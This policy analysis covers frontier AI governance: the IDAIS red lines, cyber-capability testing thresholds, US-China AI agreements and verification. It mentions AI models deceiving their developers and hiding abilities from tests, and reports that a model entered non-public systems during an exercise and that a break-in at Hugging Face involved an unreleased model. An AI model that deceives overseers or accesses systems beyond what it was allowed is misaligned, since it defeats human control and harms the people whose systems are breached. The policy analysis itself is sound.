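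*AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the EU AI Act's requirements for quality management. A European draft standard, prEN 18286, is meant to cover them all. Those requirements apply to "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and hiring tools. Separate duties apply to frontier models, and for those the EU relies on its Code of Practice. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, in 2026 the EU postponed the dates for its high-risk rules because the European standards were late.

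*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue for assessing AI systems directly, produced by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue takes an assessor through an AI application's technical properties step by step, and the paper uses facial emotion recognition as its example. A comparable catalogue for frontier models would have to cover dangerous capabilities and what happens when users remove the safeguards.

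An ISO standard specifically for frontier AI does not appear to be close, and most of the relevant work in 2026 was still research. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks, so a standards committee would have no established set to adopt. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including tests of a model's abilities, analysis of likely attackers and estimates of possible damage.

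A committee would also need to decide which developers the standard covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes counting general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if they are no more than a year behind the best. Unlike the Seoul definition, this one would clearly include Chinese developers that trail by several months.

The existing system could include a stricter test without a complete rewrite. ISO/IEC's rules for certifiers allow a management certificate to form part of a separate product certification scheme, which avoids duplicate checks. One certifier could examine how the developer makes decisions, while a specialist laboratory attacked a version of each new model with its refusals removed. The developer would need to pass both checks before publishing the weights. China and the United States would still have to agree on the pass mark and on which laboratories to trust.

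Developers could take a smaller step now by writing an outside commitment into their own management systems. If Z.ai adopted as an internal rule the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above its threshold, and sought certification, an auditor could check whether it had followed the rule. The Seoul commitments lack this independent check. But Z.ai would still choose the threshold, and unless the standard required a threshold, Z.ai could drop the rule before the next audit.

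## The red lines proposed by Western and Chinese scientists

Z.ai would have less freedom to set its own threshold if every developer had to respect the same red lines. A red line is something no AI system should do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines in March 2024, and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the list. Two months later Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide how much risk is too much.

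### Who takes part

The scientists met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, started the dialogues in October 2023. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the American nonprofit FAR.AI.

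At each meeting, the participants draft a statement and sign it as individuals. Some are influential in China. Fu Ying and Yao help lead CnAISDA, and Fu signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s.

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists also took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the officials as enthusiastic. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also from FAR.AI, Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the statements when making policy. Both accounts come from people involved in the dialogues, and neither gives an example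 of a rule that changed as a result.

### The Beijing list

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains these five lines:

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Word open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, unless people approve and help | "explicit" approval |
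| Power seeking | Act to gain too much power or influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Make it much easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out by itself an attack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm | "serious" |
| Deception | Reliably mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross another line | "consistently" |

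The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability. Read literally, they would be crossed by a developer who built such a system, even if its filters kept every customer from misusing it. This standard is stricter than leading practice, since OpenAI sells Astra with safeguards around its cyberattack abilities. The power-seeking line forbids actions, so a system could be able to seek power as long as it never did. The other four lines depend on the deception line, because a model that hid its abilities could pass any test for them.

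The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross a red line. The signatories also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, said afterwards that there was "remarkable agreement" about the lines, Silicon UK reported. The wording probably helped, because people who disagree about how much power is too much can all sign a sentence with "unduly" in it and discover their disagreement only when someone has to apply the line.

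### Proof, audits and market access

The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to give its home country's authorities a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and governments could require outside experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

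Z.ai would therefore present its evidence in Beijing, and OpenAI in Washington. This avoids the objection that China would be submitting to American inspectors, but each government would still have to trust the other's regulator. The scientists proposed an international body to bring the regulators together, agree on minimum measures and eventually check that each country enforced them. They also wanted new funds for research on verification, including software that records what a developer does and mechanisms built into AI chips.

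Under the scientists' proposal, a country that did not meet the global standards could lose access to markets. This penalty might work against a company that sells AI services abroad, but it would do little about a model whose weights are already public. Governments could also use it against rivals, since an American official who wanted Chinese models off the market would welcome a failed audit. The scientists asked governments to keep safety work "distinct from broader geostrategic competition", yet their main penalty is a trade restriction. The auditors would have to be independent of any country that stood to gain customers from a failed audit.

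Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the risks and how they might arise. That is a little unfair, because the scientists referred back to the five Beijing red lines. But those lines are also vague, because they use words like "unduly" that are too imprecise for a developer to build a quantitative safety case on.

### Shanghai and London

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on misalignment, especially models that deceive their developers. They wrote that some systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had treated such risks as mostly in the future. The scientists asked for safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify.

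The call for red lines on behaviour was a change from the Beijing list, which mostly prohibited abilities. Outsiders can observe behaviour more easily than abilities, and a developer can train a capable model not to misbehave. However, red lines on behaviour work poorly for open-weight models. Even if a developer shows that its model never attacks a network unprompted, a criminal could retrain a downloaded copy to do so.

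IDAIS lists two people from CAICT among the Shanghai signatories. CnAISDA presented the new version of the Chinese industry commitments in the same city within days. If the two signatories tried to get the red lines into that version, they evidently failed.

The London meeting produced the most practical advice about releases like the one in the example. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the meeting's statement. The scientists expected small groups and individuals to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber ability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. The delay need not be permanent and would matter most for open-weight models.

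In Beijing the scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Two years later they had in effect replaced this prohibition with a threshold, and were advising developers on how to check the identity of people who use such systems. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* noted. But by April the scientists judged that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

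### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. Z.ai is the only company in the AI Safety Index that signed as an organisation.

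The organisers gave examples of red lines but did not ask signatories to endorse particular ones, and they left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their suggested timetable was modest compared with their demand, since it ended only with the start of treaty negotiations. Governments would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, agree on clear definitions in Geneva in July, and by December open the negotiations through either a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement.

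In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than 20. They report that the same six subjects came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), about one of these workshops, also has chapters on critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice. Several of these subjects fall outside a baseline limited to catastrophic risks, and adding each one gives some government another reason to refuse the baseline.

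The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents met for two days in September without reaching a formal deal on AI. By early December there was no sign of a wider deal.

Fifteen months was a very short time to agree on red lines. The organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, as proof that rivals can agree on verifiable limits. The comparison supports red lines for developers that keep their weights private. It gives less support for open models, because inspectors can watch a chemical being destroyed but cannot confirm that every copy of a downloaded file has been deleted.

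The campaign may have more success through specialist bodies. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has begun listing ways people might misuse AI to make such weapons. Its staff know what makes a chemical weapon difficult to produce, so they are better placed than a UN summit to define "substantially".

### Turning the cyberattack line into a test

The Beijing line forbids AI that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A regulator would first have to make several decisions to apply that sentence to a model. One possible set is below.

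| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which capability? | Taking over a company's network from one stolen password, with no further human help |
| Measured how? | 60 attempts on a simulated network with active defenders, using good tools and a copy of the model without its refusals |
| What crosses the line? | One complete takeover |
| With what margin? | A warning level, which the model reaches if it takes over the network once with the defenders switched off, or gets past half the steps on average |
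| On whose evidence? | The developer's test, repeated by an independent laboratory on a network the developer has not seen |
| With what consequence? | Above the line, the weights stay private; at the warning level, defenders get the model first and the developer tests again before publishing |

Testers cannot measure financial losses on a simulated network, so they have to use a takeover of the network as a proxy. A criminal who controls a company's whole network can shut it down and demand a ransom. One such attack might cost a small company $1 million, which is far from a catastrophe. But anyone can copy a model's published weights, and a thousand such attacks would cost $1 billion.

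Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a model that failed all ten could have a true rate as high as 26 percent. After 60 failures in a row, a tester can be roughly 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, because a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail 60 independent attempts with a probability of 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. At the $46 that AISI reported for a long run with GLM-5.2, 60 attempts would cost less than $3,000.

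A 5 percent success rate is still useful to a criminal. Someone who attacked 20 similar companies would have a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one. The test can therefore show only that success is rare, while the Beijing wording requires that the model be unable to carry out such an attack.

The margin allows for the improvements people will keep making to a model after its release. They may give it better tools or train it further, so a model that narrowly fails in August could succeed by November. An open-weight developer has to account for these improvements before it publishes the weights.

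Whose evidence counts is the most political question. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can work out together which abilities to test and how to check them without exposing weights or trade secrets. For this test, a British laboratory could supply the simulated network and a Chinese laboratory could run it on the developer's own servers. The weights would stay on those servers, and the developer would not have chosen the test. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology completely, and mentions where red lines are placed and where test data comes from. A Chinese developer might suspect that a British network favoured attacks its model was good at. Using a second network built in China would be an easy way to address that suspicion.

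### Where people would disagree about the example release

Suppose the model in the example release fails all 60 attempts against active defenders but takes over the undefended network in six of 60 attempts. It has reached the warning level without crossing the red line. The developer must wait, let defenders use the model, and then test it again.

A security engineer might reasonably object to the delay. Stronger American models are already on sale, and attackers do use such tools. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack. Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. If that is right, holding back one more model does little to stop the most capable attackers and keeps a useful tool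 from people who want to find and fix flaws.

A small hospital's IT administrator might want a stricter rule, because the hospital has few defenders and its network resembles the undefended one. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort they need. Rescorla's argument is about sophisticated users, while the administrator worries about unsophisticated ones, who might be unable to get past a closed model's filters but could easily run a downloaded copy without refusals. The two could accept the same test results and still disagree, because they have different attackers in mind.

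They could also disagree about the word "autonomously". In the test, a person steals the password and the model does the rest. A strict reader might say that a person started the attack, so the model did not act by itself. A different proposal from American and Chinese experts shows why the wording matters. In September 2026 they proposed human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their main worry as an AI attack that leaves each government minutes to decide whether the other ordered it. Their rule could prevent an accidental war, but it would not obviously cover a criminal who deliberately points a model at a hospital, because a human is in control.

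The Global Call's example of a cyber red line leads to a different answer. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and it mentions attacks on hardened targets. Publishing a model's weights is an uncontrolled release. But a model that fails every time against active defenders probably cannot take down a well-protected power grid, so under this line the developer could publish it at once.

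The last problem is how long to delay publication. If defenders repair the flaws that the model finds, it may do worse on the next test even though it has not changed. The scientists in London would probably accept publication at that point, but someone who took the Beijing line literally would not, because that line is about what the model can do, however well prepared its victims are. The London approach seems more workable, since defenders also need to find flaws, but it means giving up the idea that no AI should ever have certain abilities.

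### Lines that current models may have crossed

The Beijing signatories wanted methods for applying the red lines to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them. Governments and developers did not produce these methods in time, and several of the lines now concern ordinary abilities of commercial models.

The cyberattack line is the clearest case. It is hard to argue that Astra lacks the forbidden ability when OpenAI itself found that the model had reached the company's Critical level. OpenAI's rule is to halt development of a model with critical cyber ability until adequate safeguards exist, and the Global Call's organisers cite it as an example of a red line already in use. But OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical finding, which showed that the company could decide for itself whether the rule's condition was met.

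The replication line has a different problem, which is that an open-weight model can cross it more easily than a closed one. To copy itself, a closed model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server. An open-weight model only has to download a public file and start it on a rented computer, which any competent coding agent could probably do if it had the money. The developer in the example release might therefore cross this line by publishing the weights, without giving the model any new ability.

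Self-improvement is harder to judge because AI already helps to build AI. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems take hours to complete coding work that would take expert teams weeks. If an engineer approves each change, the model clearly has human approval and assistance. But if the engineer approves a month of automated research in advance and reads a summary at the end, people could disagree about whether the approval was "explicit". A literal ban on systems that could improve themselves without permission might cover any model good enough at programming.

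The London signatories said in Beijing that no AI system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They have since reported that AI gives "substantial" help with writing virology procedures, compared with using the internet alone. This does not prove that a model has crossed the red line, because virology procedures are not weapon designs, but it is close enough that a regulator would need to know exactly where the line is.

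A red line that companies cross without consequences may be worse than none, since people learn from it that red lines are negotiable. The scientists could redraw the lines further out, which would make them enforceable again but would look like relaxing the standard again. They could also concede, as they did in London, that some of the lines are really thresholds. Only abilities with no legitimate use would then be prohibited outright, and few abilities on the Beijing list fit that description.

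### What joint authorship is worth

The main strength of the Beijing list is that Chinese scientists helped write it. About half of the roughly two dozen signatories came from Chinese universities, institutes or companies, including ByteDance's head of research. By comparison, one of the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers was from China. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, also called for international red lines at the Seoul summit, in remarks that Concordia AI published. *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 scholars from both countries supported the launch of another project on shared limits. A Chinese developer therefore cannot plausibly call the idea of red lines a Western imposition, though it can still argue that a particular test is unfair.

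The same charge could even be made against Western companies. In October 2025 campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the signatories included Zhang Peng and 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders.

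Signing a statement does not give anyone the power to enforce it, though. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed the first four IDAIS statements, and Anthropic's only signatory was a member of its technical staff. Retired diplomats and professors can advise a government but cannot ban anything, and a researcher who signs cannot stop an employer's next release.

Zhang Peng could have done more. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement, so two of the company's most senior people have endorsed the red lines or a system for enforcing them. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 resembled what the scientists recommended in London, except that the company decided on it alone and no agreed threshold triggered it.

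## Whether the United States and China could keep to a common minimum

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and it could publish its next model without waiting. A government can make every developer in its country wait, but the American and Chinese governments would each hesitate to do so unless the other did the same. Their presidents met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. By early December the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed on anything a developer must do before releasing a model.

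### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On the day of the summit, Donald Trump said he expected no new guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position.

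The visit still produced two agreements on AI: to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for the governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which nearly match. The White House called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

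In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The article also describes Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

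An incident from June 2026 shows why the criteria matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about such a case, because the computers belonged to a third country and the damage seems slight. An alert would be much more valuable if the model had entered a hospital network in Shanghai, but it would also give China evidence that an American company had broken into a Chinese hospital. American officials would be more willing to send it if the two governments had already agreed not to treat alerts as admissions of hostility.

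The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it is used only after something has gone wrong. It does not require a developer to run a test, protect its weights or delay a release.

### The Shenzhen meeting

The presidents met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that he thought rules could hamper innovation.

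The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced a more specific agreement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Officials would have to decide which actions are "major", and whether someone who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with one but much more general.

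The phrase "minimum guardrails", which appeared in headlines after the meeting, has a weaker basis and is best understood as Trump's description of a conversation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces it to a television interview in which Trump said both leaders thought at least minimum guardrails would be good. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase, and neither government appears to have published a definition.

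| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share best practices | Absent from the public summary |
| Military action | A human takes part in any major action | Xi called for human control in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's phrase, undefined | Absent from the official account |

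It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the round, and neither seems to have announced a separate session since. They may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

Testing before release is the item most closely related to safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not oblige developers to test their models. The presidents may take this further in December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

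### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

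The proposal for independent checks goes further than anything Trump and Xi have announced, because it concerns the developers themselves. The G20 is a sensible place to raise it, since the United States and China are both members. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so a president who opposes global regulation could insist on removing anything that looks like a rule. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain would then be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it has not yet made compulsory at home.

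### An illustration of the incentives

The United States and China might both fail to adopt a safeguard even if it is worth its cost to each of them. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose the United States and China each have one frontier developer. Each government decides whether to require its developer to use a set of safeguards, and requiring them costs that country 8. A developer without safeguards adds 10 to each country's expected loss, because an attack or accident involving its model could happen anywhere.

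Under these assumptions, each government would require safeguards even without a treaty, because spending 8 to avoid a loss of 10 at home would be worthwhile whatever the other government did.

Now suppose safeguards also slow a developer down. If only one country requires them, it loses an advantage worth 5 to its rival. The table shows one country's total losses in each case, so lower numbers are better.

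| What the country does | Rival requires safeguards | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Requires safeguards, no advantage at stake | 8 | 18 |
| Skips them, no advantage at stake | 10 | 20 |
| Requires safeguards, advantage of 5 at stake | 8 | 23 |
| Skips them, advantage of 5 at stake | 5 | 20 |

With the advantage at stake, the two countries face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's loss is 3 lower if it skips safeguards, whatever its rival does. Skipping them reduces the loss from 8 to 5 if the rival requires safeguards, and from 23 to 20 if the rival skips them too. If both governments reason this way, each loses 20, although each would have lost only 8 if both had required safeguards.

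An agreement with a penalty could solve the problem. Suppose a country that breaks the agreement has a 30 percent chance of being caught and penalized. Cheating saves 3, so to deter it the expected penalty must exceed 3 and the penalty itself must exceed 10 (0.3 × 10 = 3). If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 30. Better detection therefore allows milder punishment, which is useful between countries that find it hard to punish each other.

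The simplest penalty is for the other country to drop its own safeguards for a while. Each country's losses would then rise from 8 to 20, an increase just large enough to deter the cheat. But the country imposing the penalty would bear the same increase, so its government might prefer to complain and do nothing. A rival that expected this would not be deterred.

The dilemma has other solutions. With an advantage of 5 at stake, each country would require safeguards by itself if they cost less than 5 instead of 8, or if it thought an unguarded developer caused it an expected loss of more than 13 instead of 10. Sharing cheap testing methods or good evidence about the danger could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would. This is the strongest argument for Bessent's exchange of best practices, even though the exchange binds nobody.

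### What the illustration leaves out

The most important thing the illustration leaves out is competition within each country. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an American developer may worry more about a rival in San Francisco than about one in Beijing. A government that signed an agreement would have to enforce it on all its developers at once. The illustration also leaves out developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and the people in other countries who would suffer from a catastrophe without having a say.

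The two governments may also disagree about the numbers. If American officials put the harm to their country from an unguarded developer at only 6, they would not spend 8 on safeguards even without a rival. Trump's remarks about regulation suggest that he would value the lead over China highly and perhaps consider the danger small. Inspections can't settle this, because the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

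Inspectors also sometimes accuse honest countries by mistake. If they did so 10 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 15 to make honesty worthwhile, because cheating would raise a country's chance of being penalized by only 20 percentage points. Frequent false accusations would probably end the agreement first.

The illustration adds together the losses from the two developers, but some catastrophes may not work this way. If one engineered pandemic would do about as much harm as two, a country gains less from its own safeguards when its rival has none.

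Finally, the numbers would change as models improved. Suppose a more capable model caused an expected loss of 40 and its safeguards cost 15. If the advantage at stake were still 5, each government would require the safeguards by itself, but if the advantage had grown to 30, the dilemma would return. More dangerous models therefore do not necessarily make cooperation easier. People who expect AI to automate AI research tend to think that both the danger and the advantage will become very large.

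### Verification without exposing secrets

Specifying a 30 percent chance of detection is easier than achieving it, because verifiers must check a rival's compliance without learning its secrets. How hard this is depends on what they need to confirm.

| Claim to confirm | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the agreed attack test | A laboratory that both sides trust runs it on the developer's servers | The developer might supply a weaker copy of the model |
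| The published model is the one the laboratory tested | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | A swap comes to light only after publication |
| The developer is not secretly training or using a more dangerous model | Records from AI chips, visits to data centres, electricity use | The developer might use hidden or rented chips |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code. The laboratory would record the fingerprint of the model it tested. When the developer published the weights, anyone could check whether the download had the same fingerprint. For the attack test, the laboratory would also need a version without refusal training, which it should make itself from the fingerprinted original.

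For this claim, open-weight developers are easier to check than closed ones. A Chinese laboratory can download GLM-5.3 and repeat any test that Z.ai says it ran, but it cannot repeat OpenAI's tests on Astra, because OpenAI keeps the weights and its filters would interfere. An agreement that relied on published files would therefore leave Chinese companies much more exposed to inspection than American ones, and Beijing would have good reason to object.

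A company's claim that it isn't hiding anything is the hardest to confirm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a minimum that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. The IDAIS scientists proposed checking for hidden work with recording software and mechanisms built into chips, but both still need further research. Until such tools are ready, governments could confirm that companies test models before release much more reliably than they could confirm that companies keep to a limit on what they build.

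The two countries could begin by testing models whose weights are already public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same attack test on GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss and compare the scores. If the scores differed, the laboratories could find out why before anything important depended on the results.

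### Weights that nobody can recall

Most arms agreements assume that a country caught cheating can return to compliance, for instance by dismantling a missile, but a developer that has published a dangerous model cannot undo the release. Although the rival country could easily detect the breach, a penalty could only deter future breaches.

A minimum for open-weight models therefore has to apply before the weights are published. A developer could give its government the test results and a fingerprint of the weights 30 days before release. The government would then tell its counterpart that a model above a certain level was coming, so that defenders in both countries could start fixing their software. Beijing might dislike telling Washington about a Chinese product in advance, but American and British testers have already assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3, before the planned release of its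 weights.

This rule would mainly restrict Chinese companies, since they publish most of the capable open-weight models. A fair agreement would also need a rule that mainly restricts American companies, and the obvious candidate is control over powerful models that a company uses internally but has not released. Each country would then accept a restriction on what worries the other most. China would limit how its companies publish weights, and the United States would limit how its companies use unreleased models that can break into other people's systems.

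Anyone who wants GLM-5.3 already has it, so an agreement adopted in 2027 could only cover abilities beyond what is already public. A company in a third country could also publish a similar model some months later. Even if both countries kept to the minimum perfectly, it might only give defenders more time, although AISI regards that time as valuable.

### Chip controls

The US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports, and its rule on overseas data centres took effect the day of the meeting. The presidents left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

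Chip controls can support a common minimum by slowing Chinese developers, which gives American defenders longer to prepare and makes it easier for American companies to take care. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that safety rules are another way to hold Chinese companies back. A Chinese developer with too few chips would also resent using some of them for tests that an American official had demanded.

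The controls are less useful as a penalty. The United States already withholds its best chips from China for reasons unrelated to safeguards, so it cannot threaten to withhold them if China's safeguards fall short. Reuters reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they wanted to build their own chips. If that is right, losing access to the H200 would not hurt China much. An offer to relax the controls in return for verified safeguards might work better, but many in Congress would see it as rewarding a rival, and Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" on chips.

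The United States and China are discussing tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods and have agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January 2027. Because their AI dialogue began within the trade talks, negotiators could make some of these benefits depend on keeping to the minimum. But they could also overlook a missed safety test in return for larger purchases of American soybeans.

### Mistrust

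Each side has given the other reasons to doubt its motives. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. A Chinese official hearing this could conclude that Washington wanted to export leading Western practice under another name.

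Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators, by contrast, thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A government has little reason to make concessions if it believes the other side is negotiating from weakness.

The language has not warmed much since. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview he insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. The two governments may be able to keep competition separate from agreements on nuclear weapons, where no company has a product to sell, but this is harder for rules on releasing commercial models, because the companies that would have to follow them are the ones competing.

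Specialists have been cautious throughout. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, described the promise of the channels announced in May as uncertain. After the September summit, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI was a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that regular contact between working-level officials could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

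This seems right for AI too, because most of a common minimum would consist of technical details that presidents do not discuss. Officials could practise using the incident channel by sending each other test alerts on an agreed date. If nobody in the other capital answered for hours, they would find out before a real incident.

### Offers to pause if rivals do

Some companies say they would accept much more than a minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause that would apply only if rivals, including Chinese ones, verifiably stopped at the same time.

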